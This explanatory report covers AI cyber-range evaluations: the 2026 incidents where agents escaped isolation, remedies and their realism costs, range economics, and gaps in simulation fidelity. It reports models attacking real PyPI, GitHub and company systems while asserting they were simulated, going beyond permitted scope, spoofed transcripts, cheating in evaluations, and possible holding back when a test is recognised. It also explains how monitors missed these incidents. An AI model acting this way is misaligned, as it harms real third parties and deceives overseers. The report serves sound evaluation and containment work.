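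This result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that a plain statement stopped the PyPI attack. Anthropic put the statement in the output of the model's latest action, while AISI put it in a summary of past work, and perhaps the model gives more weight to what it has just seen. The two attacks were also of different kinds. Either way, evaluators can't assume that an agent will stop when it learns that its target is real.

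### Separate causes

The incidents had several causes, and each calls for its own remedy.

| Cause | Irregular's environments | AISI's ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open network path | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Statement about the internet | The prompt wrongly ruled out access | No rules for using it |
| Scope | The prompts set no limits | The prompt named the range's networks and some forbidden systems |
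| Solvable task | Some agents couldn't reach their targets | Some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed |
| Monitoring | Nobody noticed for up to seven months | General security monitoring raised an alert after about three days |
| Responsibility | Divided between developer and vendor | AISI ran the test itself |
| Test recognition | Models described real systems as simulated | Mythos 5 did the same |

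The open path was the only necessary cause. The other causes affected how likely an agent was to use the path and how long it could continue. In Irregular's environments, the false statement in the prompt made the open path more dangerous, because a model that believes the statement has to conclude that every website it reaches is part of the exercise.

Impossible tasks encourage an agent to look outside the simulation. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more "creative" and transgressive methods, but it also found that agents sometimes overstepped even when they had all the instructions they needed. In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Agents should at least have a way to give up on a task.

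The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the Anthropic incidents are one problem in the evaluation supply chain, not four separate model failures. The shared vendor explains why models from two companies found the same opening, but not why Mythos 5 went through with the GitHub attack so much more often than other models given the same transcript. The industry has problems with both vendors and models, and fixing the vendor problem would mostly hide the model problem.

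### What each remedy costs in realism

Cutting off internet access is the most reliable protection. It makes the test less realistic because the agent can't look up documentation or fetch tools, though this matters less for models that can write their own tools. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy with the internet off.

A short allowlist, which lets the agent reach only named sites, is a common compromise. It would have to be very strict, because any site that accepts contributions from the public is a way out. PyPI and GitHub are obvious sites to include for downloading tools, but they are also the two sites that Mythos 5 used in its attacks. A local copy of such a site is safer if the agent can download from it but not publish to it. However, the copy slowly goes out of date, and the evaluator has to guess which tools the agent will need.

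A simulated internet goes further by putting imitation websites, email and software registries inside the range. Mock platforms already do this on a small scale. When an agent in Vending-Bench tried to contact the FBI about its daily fee, the message never reached the FBI because the agent's email existed only in the simulator. A convincing imitation of the wider internet would be expensive to build, and an agent may notice the gaps in a cheaper one.

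Simulated internets can also make a leak worse. Mythos 5 dismissed real websites as "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment", and the internal research model concluded that it was looking at a replica of the entire internet. A model that has learned to expect elaborate simulations can easily dismiss the real internet as another one. Evaluators therefore still have to seal simulated internets off from the real one.

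Stating the scope barely reduces realism, since professional penetration testers also work within written limits. Anthropic suggested in July that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept its models off the internet, but its later experiments cast doubt on this. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the scope was the last thing it read, in 55% when one more step came between the reminder and the decision, and in 40% when three more steps did. The PyPI run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so a limit stated at the start could be far more than three steps from a decision. Such a limit might still work better than a reminder to a model that is already out of bounds, but AISI's prompt named the permitted networks and nine Mythos 5 runs still went beyond them.

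Evaluators need to check fictional names too. Internet standards reserve certain endings, such as ".test", that never lead to a real website. These are safe, but they reveal that the target is fake. An evaluator who wants a realistic name can register the address, so that an agent that gets out finds only the evaluator's own server. This costs a few pounds a year and would have removed Opus 4.7's reason to attack a real company.

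A live monitor that only watches does not make the test less realistic. But agents on a cyber range are supposed to attack things, so a monitor that looks for malicious behaviour would raise alarms constantly. It has to judge where the agent is acting instead, which it can do from network traffic. Reading the agent's reasoning is less reliable. Anthropic tested monitors that review this reasoning after a run, and they missed the PyPI incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour. Turning the standard cyber classifiers back on would also have blocked the three main incidents, along with much of what the evaluator wanted to measure.

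Transcripts can also be false. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. This is another reason to keep a record of network traffic somewhere the agent can't write to.

On a range with a planted path, an evaluator can easily check that a task is solvable by running a script that follows the path, as Zhou and colleagues did before testing agents on their controllers. Nobody can run this check on a range like Zero Energy, which has no planted path. Such ranges are the most likely to leave an agent with no permitted way forward, so they need the strictest isolation.

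Checks on outside testers restrict access to models more than they reduce the realism of tests. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, isolation, monitoring and stopping conditions with its testers. Large testing firms can meet such requirements, but a university group may not be able to, and fewer independent testers would then have access to the strongest models. The most useful check is a simple script inside the range that tries to reach an outside address before a run starts. The run goes ahead only if that attempt fails.

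Several safeguards are better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If three safeguards each fail independently in one run out of 20, all three fail together in one run out of 8,000 (20³), which would still happen about 18 times over 141,006 runs. In Anthropic's case, the safeguards failed for a common reason, which was that both companies believed the internet was off. The prompt repeated the mistake, and nobody was watching for the traffic that would have revealed it.

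### What evaluators have changed

After its incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), AISI announced that it had completed the first phase of improvements and could resume most evaluation work. With support from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of its tests and environments. Agents now get internet access only when the evaluator can justify it. AISI had also promised to check that tasks are correctly specified and that an agent can solve them by the intended route.

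Governments have started to publish guidance on such measures. The Australian guidance *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, recommends considering in advance how an agent might misuse its tools, giving it short-lived credentials and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, which fits the evidence from Mythos 5.

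Outside reviews have begun as well. METR spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, investigating the Hugging Face attack. Its broader agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks, gives it access to transcripts from outside the incident period, and lets employees share confidential information. AISI also plans a review by METR. In each case, the organisation under review decides how much the reviewer can see, so these reviews are weaker than mandatory inspections.

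The incidents also gave evaluators something new to measure, namely how often an agent leaves its permitted scope. Measuring this safely requires a simulation in which even the forbidden targets are fake. AISI reported on 28 September that in such simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

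Anthropic built a simulated version of the PyPI incident and found the opposite trend in its own models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. A full simulation therefore can't show whether a model would attack real people or only targets it correctly identifies as fake. On the open internet, Mythos 5 also stated that its environment was simulated, but the systems were real.

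## What do these environments cost to build and run?

Building a cyber range costs far more than running a model against it. AISI and its partners spent five months building Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it for a median of $168 in tokens. Most of the money pays for specialists' time, so the cost per test depends mainly on how many models an evaluator can test before the range becomes too easy.

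### Five months of specialist work

Designing, building and securing the network took five months, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, a Bulgarian news report. News coverage doesn't give the number of people or the budget, so any total is a guess. If four specialists worked on it full time and each cost their employer $12,000 a month, the total would be 4 × 5 × $12,000 = $240,000. At that rate, one person working alone would have cost $60,000.

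Builders can work faster when they start from an existing design. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says a team took less than three months to build isolated networks imitating a power grid for Cyber Fortress, a 2025 US exercise. The team started from a reference design, a set of already tested configurations. The networks served more than 200 participants at once. AWS sells the cloud services involved, so it has an interest in making the work look quick. A training exercise also only has to satisfy its participants, while Zero Energy had to withstand agents looking for any route its designers had missed.

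Copying a finished virtual network takes only more server capacity, but a second copy of PNNL's small water treatment plant would need its own real pumps, tanks and controllers. An evaluator who wants dozens of runs on such a plant has to do them one after another or buy another set of equipment.

More money wouldn't quickly produce more people who can build ranges. A hacking puzzle needs somebody who can set up a few containers, but a range needs people who can also configure firewalls, run Windows networks, install realistic monitoring and, for industrial targets, imitate controllers. Ghanem blames the shortage on the demand for such people to defend real networks, and compared ranges to staging environments, the copies of their own systems on which companies test changes. Good staging environments are also rare, because engineers would rather secure the real system than keep a copy up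 to date.

AI companies and governments also hire from the same small group of vendors. SpecterOps offers both of them dozens of ready-made scenarios, custom ranges and managed hosting. The company lists no prices on its sales page and asks customers to get in touch.

### What a run costs in tokens

A full attempt on The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges, costs about £65, according to LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, which summarizes a March 2026 blog post from the National Cyber Security Centre. This is the earliest price for a run on an AISI range. AISI helped write the post, according to its *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the time, completed about half of the steps. The prices for Zero Energy come from Help Net Security and Engadget.

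| Range and model | Run | Time | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 | One attempt, unfinished | Not given | About £65 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | Fastest | 5 hours 18 minutes | About $50 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | Median | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | Median | 42.6 hours | $429 |

Twelve runs at the median cost of $168 come to about $2,016, though a few long runs could push the true total higher. That is less than 1% of the hypothetical $240,000 cost of building the range, and about 3% of the cost for one person working alone.

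All three Zero Energy rows work out to about $10 an hour, so the newer model was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. That rate is below the UK minimum wage.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost about $2.30 per million. An attempt on The Last Ones that used its whole budget of 100 million tokens would have cost £0.65 per million, less than half as much after converting the currency. The models have different prices, but the kind of token also matters. An agent typically sends its whole history back to the model at every step, and providers often charge much less for text they have recently processed. A run that mostly rereads old text therefore costs less than one that writes a lot of new text, even if both use the same number of tokens.

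The cost of a successful attack also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost of one success is

*c* ÷ *p*.

On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, so a success cost about the same as an attempt. If it had succeeded in only 3 of 10 runs, each success would have cost $168 ÷ 0.3 = $560. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, so we can't tell from the £65 what a complete attack would have cost.

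### What the token price leaves out

Token prices don't include the computers that run the range. Twelve runs of 42.6 hours, one after another, would take about three weeks, possibly longer than AISI has with a model before its release. AISI can finish sooner by running several attempts at once, but each attempt needs its own copy of the network, which takes more server capacity. Commercial operating systems and security products usually need licences too.

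A test that covers many networks needs even more computer time. Liu and colleagues ran six AI systems three times each on 8 internal networks and 15 web applications. That is 6 × 3 × 23 = 414 runs, not counting any runs with extra hints. If each run took the full two hours allowed, a server handling one run at a time would need 828 hours, or about five weeks. This is why their software can deploy many targets in parallel.

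Technical faults also waste money. Replacing GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run on Zero Energy, for example, would have taken nearly two more days and cost about $429.

Staff have to supervise the runs, and after the incidents of summer 2026, evaluators can hardly treat this as optional. AISI monitored the models during the Zero Energy runs, according to the Romanian news report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* (cursdeguvernare.ro).

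Somebody also has to review the transcripts to find out how the agent succeeded. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a count of successes isn't reliable without that review. If a specialist costs $100 an hour and needs four hours per run, reviewing 12 runs would cost $4,800, more than twice the token bill. AISI has released a tool called Transect that helps people follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. It should make reviewing faster, but a person still has to do it.

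AISI's optstop tool saves money on runs by stopping tests once the estimate is precise or stable enough. If a model succeeds in all of its first six runs on Zero Energy, the 95% interval for its true success rate has a lower limit of 54%. Six more successful runs would cost about $1,000 and raise that limit to 74%. Another twelve would cost about $2,000 and raise it to 86%. The evaluator has to set the stopping rule before the test, because stopping as soon as the results look good would make the model seem better than it is.

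Active defenders would probably add the most cost. Sperisen and colleagues warn that they make a range more expensive to build, and they would also add to the cost of every run. One person watching 12 runs of 15.4 hours each would be on duty for about 185 hours, and a real security team has more than one person. An AI defender could work through the night, but it would use tokens for as long as the attack lasted.

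### How long a range stays useful

A range is useful for comparing models only while some do better on it than others. Its useful life starts when the first model succeeds, or earlier if the range gives partial credit, and ends when every model succeeds, because the range can no longer measure improvement.

Useful life matters more to the budget than the price of tokens. If a range costs *B* to build and an evaluator tests *n* models on it, at a running cost of *R* each, the average cost per model is

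*B* ÷ *n* + *R*.

If an environment costs $240,000 to build (*B*) and $2,000 to run for each model (*R*), the total cost per model is $82,000 when testing three models and $14,000 when testing twenty. Halving the token price would save only $1,000 per model.

The Last Ones has been useful for a long time. Its steps allow partial credit, so it could distinguish between models as old as GPT-4o, from 2024, long before the first complete runs in April 2026, when most attempts still failed.

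Zero Energy has no planted path to divide into steps, and the published results record only whether a model reached the goal. It separated GPT-5.6 Sol from the two Astra models, but every score was either zero or full marks, so it measures gradual progress less sensitively than The Last Ones.

Models also solved Zero Energy sooner than AISI had predicted. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told *The Guardian* that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", Engadget reported. A model that could solve the range may already have been available when AISI finished building it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, AISI built its harder ranges after testing Claude Mythos Preview in April. Five months of work that began then would have ended in September, when OpenAI started releasing GPT-6 Astra.

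Any range that takes months to build risks being too easy for the newest models by the time it is finished. AISI reports that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. If the doubling time is four months, that length grows by a factor of about 2.4 during a five-month build. Designers therefore have to aim well beyond what the best current model can do, which means they can't use any current model to check whether the difficulty is right.

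Evaluators also need several teams if ranges take longer to build than they stay useful. If a range takes five months to build and stays useful for two, an evaluator would need three teams on overlapping schedules to always have a suitable range (5 ÷ 2 = 2.5, rounded up). The shortage of builders then limits how many ranges an evaluator can have, whatever its budget.

A range can stay useful after the best models have solved it. The two Astra models still differ in time and cost, although these also depend on the provider's speed and prices. Zero Energy could also show when open-weight models, which are free to download, reach the same level. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre expects this during 2027, because AISI has found that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by four to six months.

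### Reusing a range with different settings

Changing a finished network is cheaper than building a new one. According to Mathur, the next version of Zero Energy will have stronger network isolation as well as the second starting position. AISI could also install newer security updates, find a way to run the Windows protections it had switched off, or add a security team. Each change would make the test harder without requiring a new company and documents.

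Hints like those in AgentCyberRange can make a range easier in the same way. A network that is too hard for weak models at the lowest hint level may still reveal differences between them at the highest.

However, every version of a range shares the original network's peculiarities, so a model that happens to suit one will probably suit the others. Reuse also exposes the range to the developers whose models it tests, because when an evaluator runs a model on its developer's servers, everything the agent reads and writes passes through them. Unless the developer agrees not to keep or train on this data, later models could learn the route through the network. Moving the weaknesses and changing the passwords would help, but changing only the machines' names probably wouldn't.

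### Generating ranges automatically

Automated generation could reduce the need for scarce range builders. In February 2025, Ghanem objected that generated ranges lose the coherent story connecting one machine to the next, but that objection concerned tools that combine parts by fixed rules.

RangeFactory's AI agents build each network around an attack path. This could keep the story along that path coherent, because the agents can write a document on one machine that refers to another. But the rest of the simulated company may not make sense, and an agent can't search realistically if the only meaningful documents are the ones it needs.

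RangeFactory's trial runs show that its ranges are solvable, but not that they are realistic. Its 1,148 ranges contain only 287 distinct attack chains, an average of four ranges per chain, so they are less varied than the total suggests.

Evaluators could test Ghanem's objection directly by running the same models on generated and hand-built ranges with similar estimated human completion times. If the models ranked in the same order on both sets, the missing story would matter little for comparing models. If a model did much worse on the hand-built ranges, evaluators could check its transcripts for failures to connect information from different machines. Until someone runs this test, and while RangeFactory's method filters out the hardest networks, generated ranges seem best suited to cheap, frequent tests of ordinary models, with specialists' time reserved for a few of the hardest ranges.

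### Sharing ranges and results

Open releases such as AgentCyberRange let many groups, including those at universities, start testing without spending five months building a range, though they still pay for tokens and staff. An evaluator can keep a few similar ranges private to detect whether later models have trained on the published files, since a model that does much better on the public ranges has probably done so.

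Researchers can also share results from a range without giving others access to it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reuses AISI's data from The Last Ones, treating each milestone an agent reached as a separate result to study the effect of computing power without paying for new runs. Reusing data is one of the cheapest ways to get more out of a range, but it only works for questions that the original runs can answer.

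Commercial facilities spread the building cost over many customers. In December 2025, Hack The Box announced a range for AI agents and human teams, with thousands of continuously updated targets. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) describes it as a service for companies and governments but gives no price. Such a company can also cheaply supply human results for comparison. In an April 2025 contest, AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges, about as well as 403 human teams, but people did far better on the final multi-step challenges.

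A shared facility, such as CESER's Stormbreaker testbed, can also make sense for industrial systems, since few evaluators could justify buying their own plant. But a mistake in a shared environment can affect every evaluator that uses it. The open internet connection in Irregular's environments affected both Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests.

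## What do simulated worlds leave out, and how much does it change the result?

Nobody can afford to copy a whole company, and an evaluator doesn't need to. A simulated company has no canteen menu on its intranet, which is a flaw only if agents would do better or worse with one there. Fidelity is how closely an environment matches the real system in the respects that affect the result. To find out whether a detail is one of those respects, designers can add it to the range, run the same agents again and compare the scores:

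bias from an omission = score without the detail − score with it.

Suppose an agent finishes 60% of its runs on a simulated network with no security team, and 20% after the evaluator adds one. Leaving out the team inflated the score by 40 percentage points. If adding a canteen menu to the original simulation keeps the score at 60%, the evaluator doesn't need to include it.

Whether a missing detail matters depends on the question being studied and the real system being simulated. When Zhou and colleagues replaced real industrial controllers with software copies, agents controlled the simulated process about as well as before but gained access to the controller far more easily. The copies were therefore good enough for studying sabotage but misleading for studying access. Similarly, a range without defenders closely resembles a dental practice with 15 computers, which probably has nobody watching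 its network, but it is a poor substitute for a bank.

### The omissions AISI reports

AISI acknowledged in April 2026 that The Last Ones was an easier target than many real networks. It had no active defenders or defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The ranges still had these gaps in July, when AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models. Zero Energy has software that blocks malicious programs, but AISI's report on it listed more caveats, which Help Net Security summarises.

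The table combines the two lists. The directions for defenders and alarms on The Last Ones come from AISI, and most of the others are inferences.

| Omission or difference | Range | Likely effect on the agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody watching or responding | Both | Too high |
| No defensive software, no penalty for alarms | The Last Ones | Too high |
| Some Windows protections switched off | Zero Energy | Too high |
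| No security updates from September 2026 or later | Zero Energy | Too high for companies that update promptly |
| Unintended access to internal systems at the start | Zero Energy | Too high for an attack from outside |
| Small network | Both | Probably too high |
| No real users | Zero Energy | Probably too low |
| No outdated systems | Zero Energy | Too low |
| No cloud identity services | Zero Energy | Unknown |
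| One narrow goal | Zero Energy | Either |
| Improvable scaffold, limited budget, no human help | Zero Energy | Too low |

The direction of some of these effects depends on the company that the range represents. The National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to fix weaknesses within hours, not days, which suggests that many take longer. A simulated network last updated several months ago may therefore represent an ordinary company fairly but be easier to attack than a careful company's network.

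A freshly built range has no real users, who would mostly help an attacker. Employees can fall for deceptive messages, keep passwords in documents and stay logged in on shared machines. It also has no old systems, which help attackers because a forgotten server that nobody updates is often the weakest machine on a network. This fits a remark by Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

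Cloud identity services could make an attack easier or harder. When an outside provider checks employees' logins, an intruder who takes over the company's own servers doesn't necessarily control every account. But attackers can reach the provider's login page from anywhere, which gives them another target.

The narrow goal on Zero Energy can overstate or understate the harm an agent could do. An agent succeeds without carrying out an actual theft, but one that took over the whole corporate side of the company and got no further would fail, even though a real company would call that a disaster.

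The table gives the direction of each bias but not its size, so nobody can add the biases up to tell whether the overall score is too high or too low. Engadget reports that AISI expects the models' abilities to exceed its published results. This seems right for the ways the test held the agents back, such as the budget, but it isn't evidence of how they would do against a security team. The only way to find out how much an omission affects the score is to change that part of the test and run it again.

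### Adding a defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes the most direct test of this kind, in which the same attacker faced the same networks with and without AI defenders. On MHBench's simulated networks, the attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, had 60 minutes to collect flags from the machines. The defenders could watch logs, block connections, stop programs and change passwords. The table shows how many flags the attacker took.

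| Defence | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on one important machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent with control of every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Defending a single machine hardly helped. The large network had ten web servers with the same flaw, so an agent defending one left nine open. In one set-up with a single defender, the attacker took 21 flags, one more than it took with no defender. A difference of a flag or two is therefore probably due to chance, especially since the results table gives only one figure for each set-up.

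The paper's summary reports that defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. That range leaves out the defence of a single machine, where the attacker still took 60% to 70% of the flags. The paper's defence scores also need checking against the undefended result. A defender on a database server scored 33% because the attacker missed 10 of 30 flags, but the attacker had also missed 10 with no defender.

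The perfect defences are also suspicious, because on the larger network the defenders won by blocking incoming connections on all the machines, which made every server unreachable. A real company would lose its website and internal services, which is much of the damage it hired a security team to prevent. The range had no customers or employees to lock out, so this defence had no downside there. The missing users probably made the attacker's score too low. A script that checks whether ordinary requests still get an answer would expose the problem, as Ho's regular health checks did for a simulated water works.

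*Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) illustrates how unrealistic a quick lockdown is. Microsoft advises running each new protective rule in a watch-only mode for 30 days before enforcing it, to see which legitimate programs it would disrupt, whereas the AI defenders on the smaller network finished their first round of hardening in 3 to 15 minutes.

A short time limit can also make a delay look like a successful defence. On the small network, a defender on one web server delayed the attacker's first flag from minute 29 to minute 53. The session ended seven minutes later with four flags taken, and the attacker might have taken more with more time.

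The study also used two commercial ranges without a time limit, where the defender got a 30-minute head start, a plan of the network and administrators' passwords. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker went from taking all 16 machines to taking none. In a company network, it took 45% fewer machines and progressed about three times more slowly.

Replacing the defender's model changed the result again. A smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the intruder in the company network ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but it failed to change the compromised passwords and locked itself out of machines. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defender. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics or for the company that supplies the commercial ranges, so they have an interest in the idea succeeding. Their results still show that "with an active defender" is too vague a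 description of a test, because the effect ranged from nothing to a complete block depending on the defender and how it acted.

AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy includes endpoint protection, but AISI doesn't seem to have published results from a range where anyone responds to an attack.

### Defences in the Fudan networks

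AgentCyberRange includes defences, but its results can't show how much those defences matter. Liu and colleagues report that four of its eight networks require agents to evade defences. In one of them, a program quarantines suspicious files, monitors running programs and outgoing connections, and blocks whatever looks malicious.

Liu and colleagues don't report results for the same network with its defences on and off. Comparing the defended networks with the others wouldn't isolate the effect of the defences, because the networks also differ in layout and in the weaknesses they contain. For example, one has 15 machines on three subnets and another has 21 on seven.

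Rerunning one network with its monitoring program switched off would settle this for that network. Three attempts by one agent would take at most six hours under the benchmark's time limit, and other researchers could run them without permission because the benchmark is public.

The scoring also deducts no points when agents set off decoy alarms, which they did repeatedly. The alarms only used up steps, but they would matter much more on a network where one alarm could end the attack.

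### Alarms and background noise

Irregular's results suggest that ranges without defenders overstate how dangerous new models have become. Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on short tasks. Astra scored 100% in simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94%, and 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. In evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. If this pattern holds more widely, models have improved most at the skills that ranges without defenders test and hardly at all at evasion, which those ranges leave out.

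A simple calculation shows how much staying unnoticed could matter. If an attack includes *k* noisy actions and the defenders notice each one with probability *q*, independently of the others, the attacker goes unnoticed with probability

(1 − *q*)ᵏ.

If an attacker takes 100 noisy actions and each has a 1% chance of being noticed, it escapes notice in 37% of runs. If the chance is 5%, it escapes in less than 1%. An agent that finishes every run on an unmonitored range could therefore succeed fairly often or almost never on a monitored one, depending on a detection rate that the unmonitored range doesn't measure.

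In real companies *q* may be small because analysts receive so many false alarms. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of security centres that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about 2 to 13 a day, were linked to true attacks. In a range with no employees, almost every alert would come from the attacker, and a defender could respond to all of them.

A range without users is harder to attack only when someone is monitoring it. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (2026) argues that realistic ranges need unpredictable user activity as background noise, along with human mistakes such as falling for phishing. Designers can statistically imitate the timing and size of network traffic, but only if they have recordings of real traffic. No published experiment seems to have added imitated traffic to a range and measured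 how an AI agent's success changes.

A range can have commercial security software installed and still miss attacks. Prinos and Brush cite an earlier assessment that tested 11 commercial products against four attack scenarios and found that most neither blocked nor logged the majority of attacks. This finding may be out of date because the leading products have since gained automatic responses. Evaluators should still check what a product catches before they describe a range as defended.

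Evaluators who can't include a live defender could check after the run which of the agent's actions would have triggered alarms. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), a study of attacking agents, leaves detectability to future work but notes that its logs already contain behaviour that standard monitoring tools look for. Replaying such logs through detection software would show when a security team might have received its first warning. It wouldn't show whether anyone would have read the warning or how the agent would have reacted to being caught.

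### Information, scaffolds and budgets

Ranges also leave out what an attacker might already know. A former employee may remember the network's layout, and a criminal may have bought stolen documents. AgentCyberRange's hint levels change only the information in the prompt, so they measure the effect of such knowledge. The table gives each system's average success in the internal networks.

| Model | Entry points only | Plus a network map | Plus known weaknesses |
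|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |

The list of weaknesses doubled Opus 4.7's score but raised GLM-5.1's by only about three points. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were the two strongest systems, and GPT-5.5 scored about twice as high as Opus 4.7 without the list but about one and a half times as high with it. An evaluator who tests only agents without such a list can therefore misjudge both the danger from a well-informed attacker and the gap between models.

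The map did not help most of the systems, and Opus 4.7 did worse with it. Its runs averaged 70 minutes with the map and 92 without it, so it may have decided too early that it had finished. The worse results could also be due to chance or to the removal of 12 Opus 4.7 runs that ended in refusals.

Two direct tests of whether better scaffolds raise scores found little effect. Liu and colleagues tried PentestGPT-V2, a scaffold built for penetration testing, on some internal-network tasks that every agent had failed, with the same prompt and budget. It failed them too, because it didn't look for useful documents on the machines it had taken over. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* compared an agent working alone with one that could recruit helpers, on a practice network with 27 flags. Opus 4.6 took 14 flags either way.

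In a third arrangement, where the helpers could also talk to each other, Opus 4.6 appeared to do much better, with 19 flags. Only 14 were legitimate, because the agents had found published solutions to the exercise online. Real targets don't have published solutions.

Neither test rules out a large gain from a different scaffold, especially for weaker models. On The Last Ones, the open-weight GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says its data can't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. A scaffold that keeps better notes could fix a planning problem but probably not a missing skill. AISI also says it made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly.

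The same number of tokens also costs an attacker different amounts depending on the model. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts would help only if each had a realistic chance of success, which a test with ten runs can't rule out.

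### When an agent suspects a test

Test recognition is an agent's judgement, right or wrong, about whether its surroundings are simulated. It can make the agent's measured ability too high or too low. An agent that recognises a hacking exercise has reason to believe a solution exists, so it may persist where a real intruder would give up. It might also hold back if it expects a high score to lead to restrictions.

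The distortion is more serious when evaluators want to know what an agent would choose to do. The AgentCyberRange prompt tells agents that the environment is isolated and that every action in it is authorised. This makes sense for testing whether an agent can break in, although Opus 4.7 still refused 12 times. But it makes the results useless as evidence about whether the agent would attack someone without permission.

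Suppose an agent believes it is in a simulation in a share *r* of its runs. It acts harmfully in a share *s* of those runs and a share *w* of the others. The evaluator measures

*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *w*,

but wants to know *w*. If beliefs make no difference, *s* and *w* are equal and the measurement is correct. The error grows with the difference between them and with the share of runs in which the agent believes in the simulation.

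Anthropic's experiments after its 2026 incidents suggest that the error from simulation differs greatly between models. Mythos 5 went ahead about as often when evidence led it to write that its target might be real. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, by contrast, took severely harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated.

These results don't show that the newer models would never harm a real system. Suppose one of them had stated that it was in a simulation in 90 of 100 runs, and had acted harmfully in 30 of those 90 and in none of the other 10. Only those 10 runs would show how it behaves without that belief, and they would be compatible with a true rate of harmful action anywhere from 0 to 31%. *r* itself is also uncertain, because a model's written statements aren't a reliable record of what it believes, as Anthropic now accepts.

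People often suggest clearer instructions for this problem. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes a report's judgement that they might have defined the test's scope and prevented the agents' behaviour. The evaluators hadn't foreseen the need, partly because the models had been trained to follow a written set of principles. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, agreed that a better prompt might avoid a particular deception but said that no wording would work in every case, because so much depends on context that the models don't grasp.

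AISI's later replays support his doubt, at least for Mythos 5, which kept attacking a target that it had described in its notes as a real person. Running the same test in several versions that vary in realism is a better check than rewording one prompt. If the rate of harmful actions stays the same across versions, the agent's awareness of being tested probably isn't driving it. If the rate falls as the environment becomes more realistic, even the most realistic version may overstate how often the agent would act harmfully in the real world.

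### Realism against repeatability

An evaluator needs to give two models the same test to compare them fairly, but some of the features that make a range realistic also make it vary between runs. The clearest example is a live human defender, who may be alert in one run and away in another.

Suppose an agent takes over a network in 80% of runs when the defender is distracted and 20% when the defender is alert, and that each happens half the time. The agent's overall success rate is 50%. An evaluator tests two equally good models ten times each, and by chance the defender is alert in seven of the first model's runs and three of the second's. The expected scores are

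0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 38% and 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 80% = 62%.

The second model looks much better because its defender was less alert. The evaluator can correct for this by giving each model five runs against an alert defender and five against a distracted one, but that requires a defender who can follow a schedule. Human defenders also learn between runs. By the tenth run, they would know where the attack usually starts, so the model tested last would face the hardest opponent.

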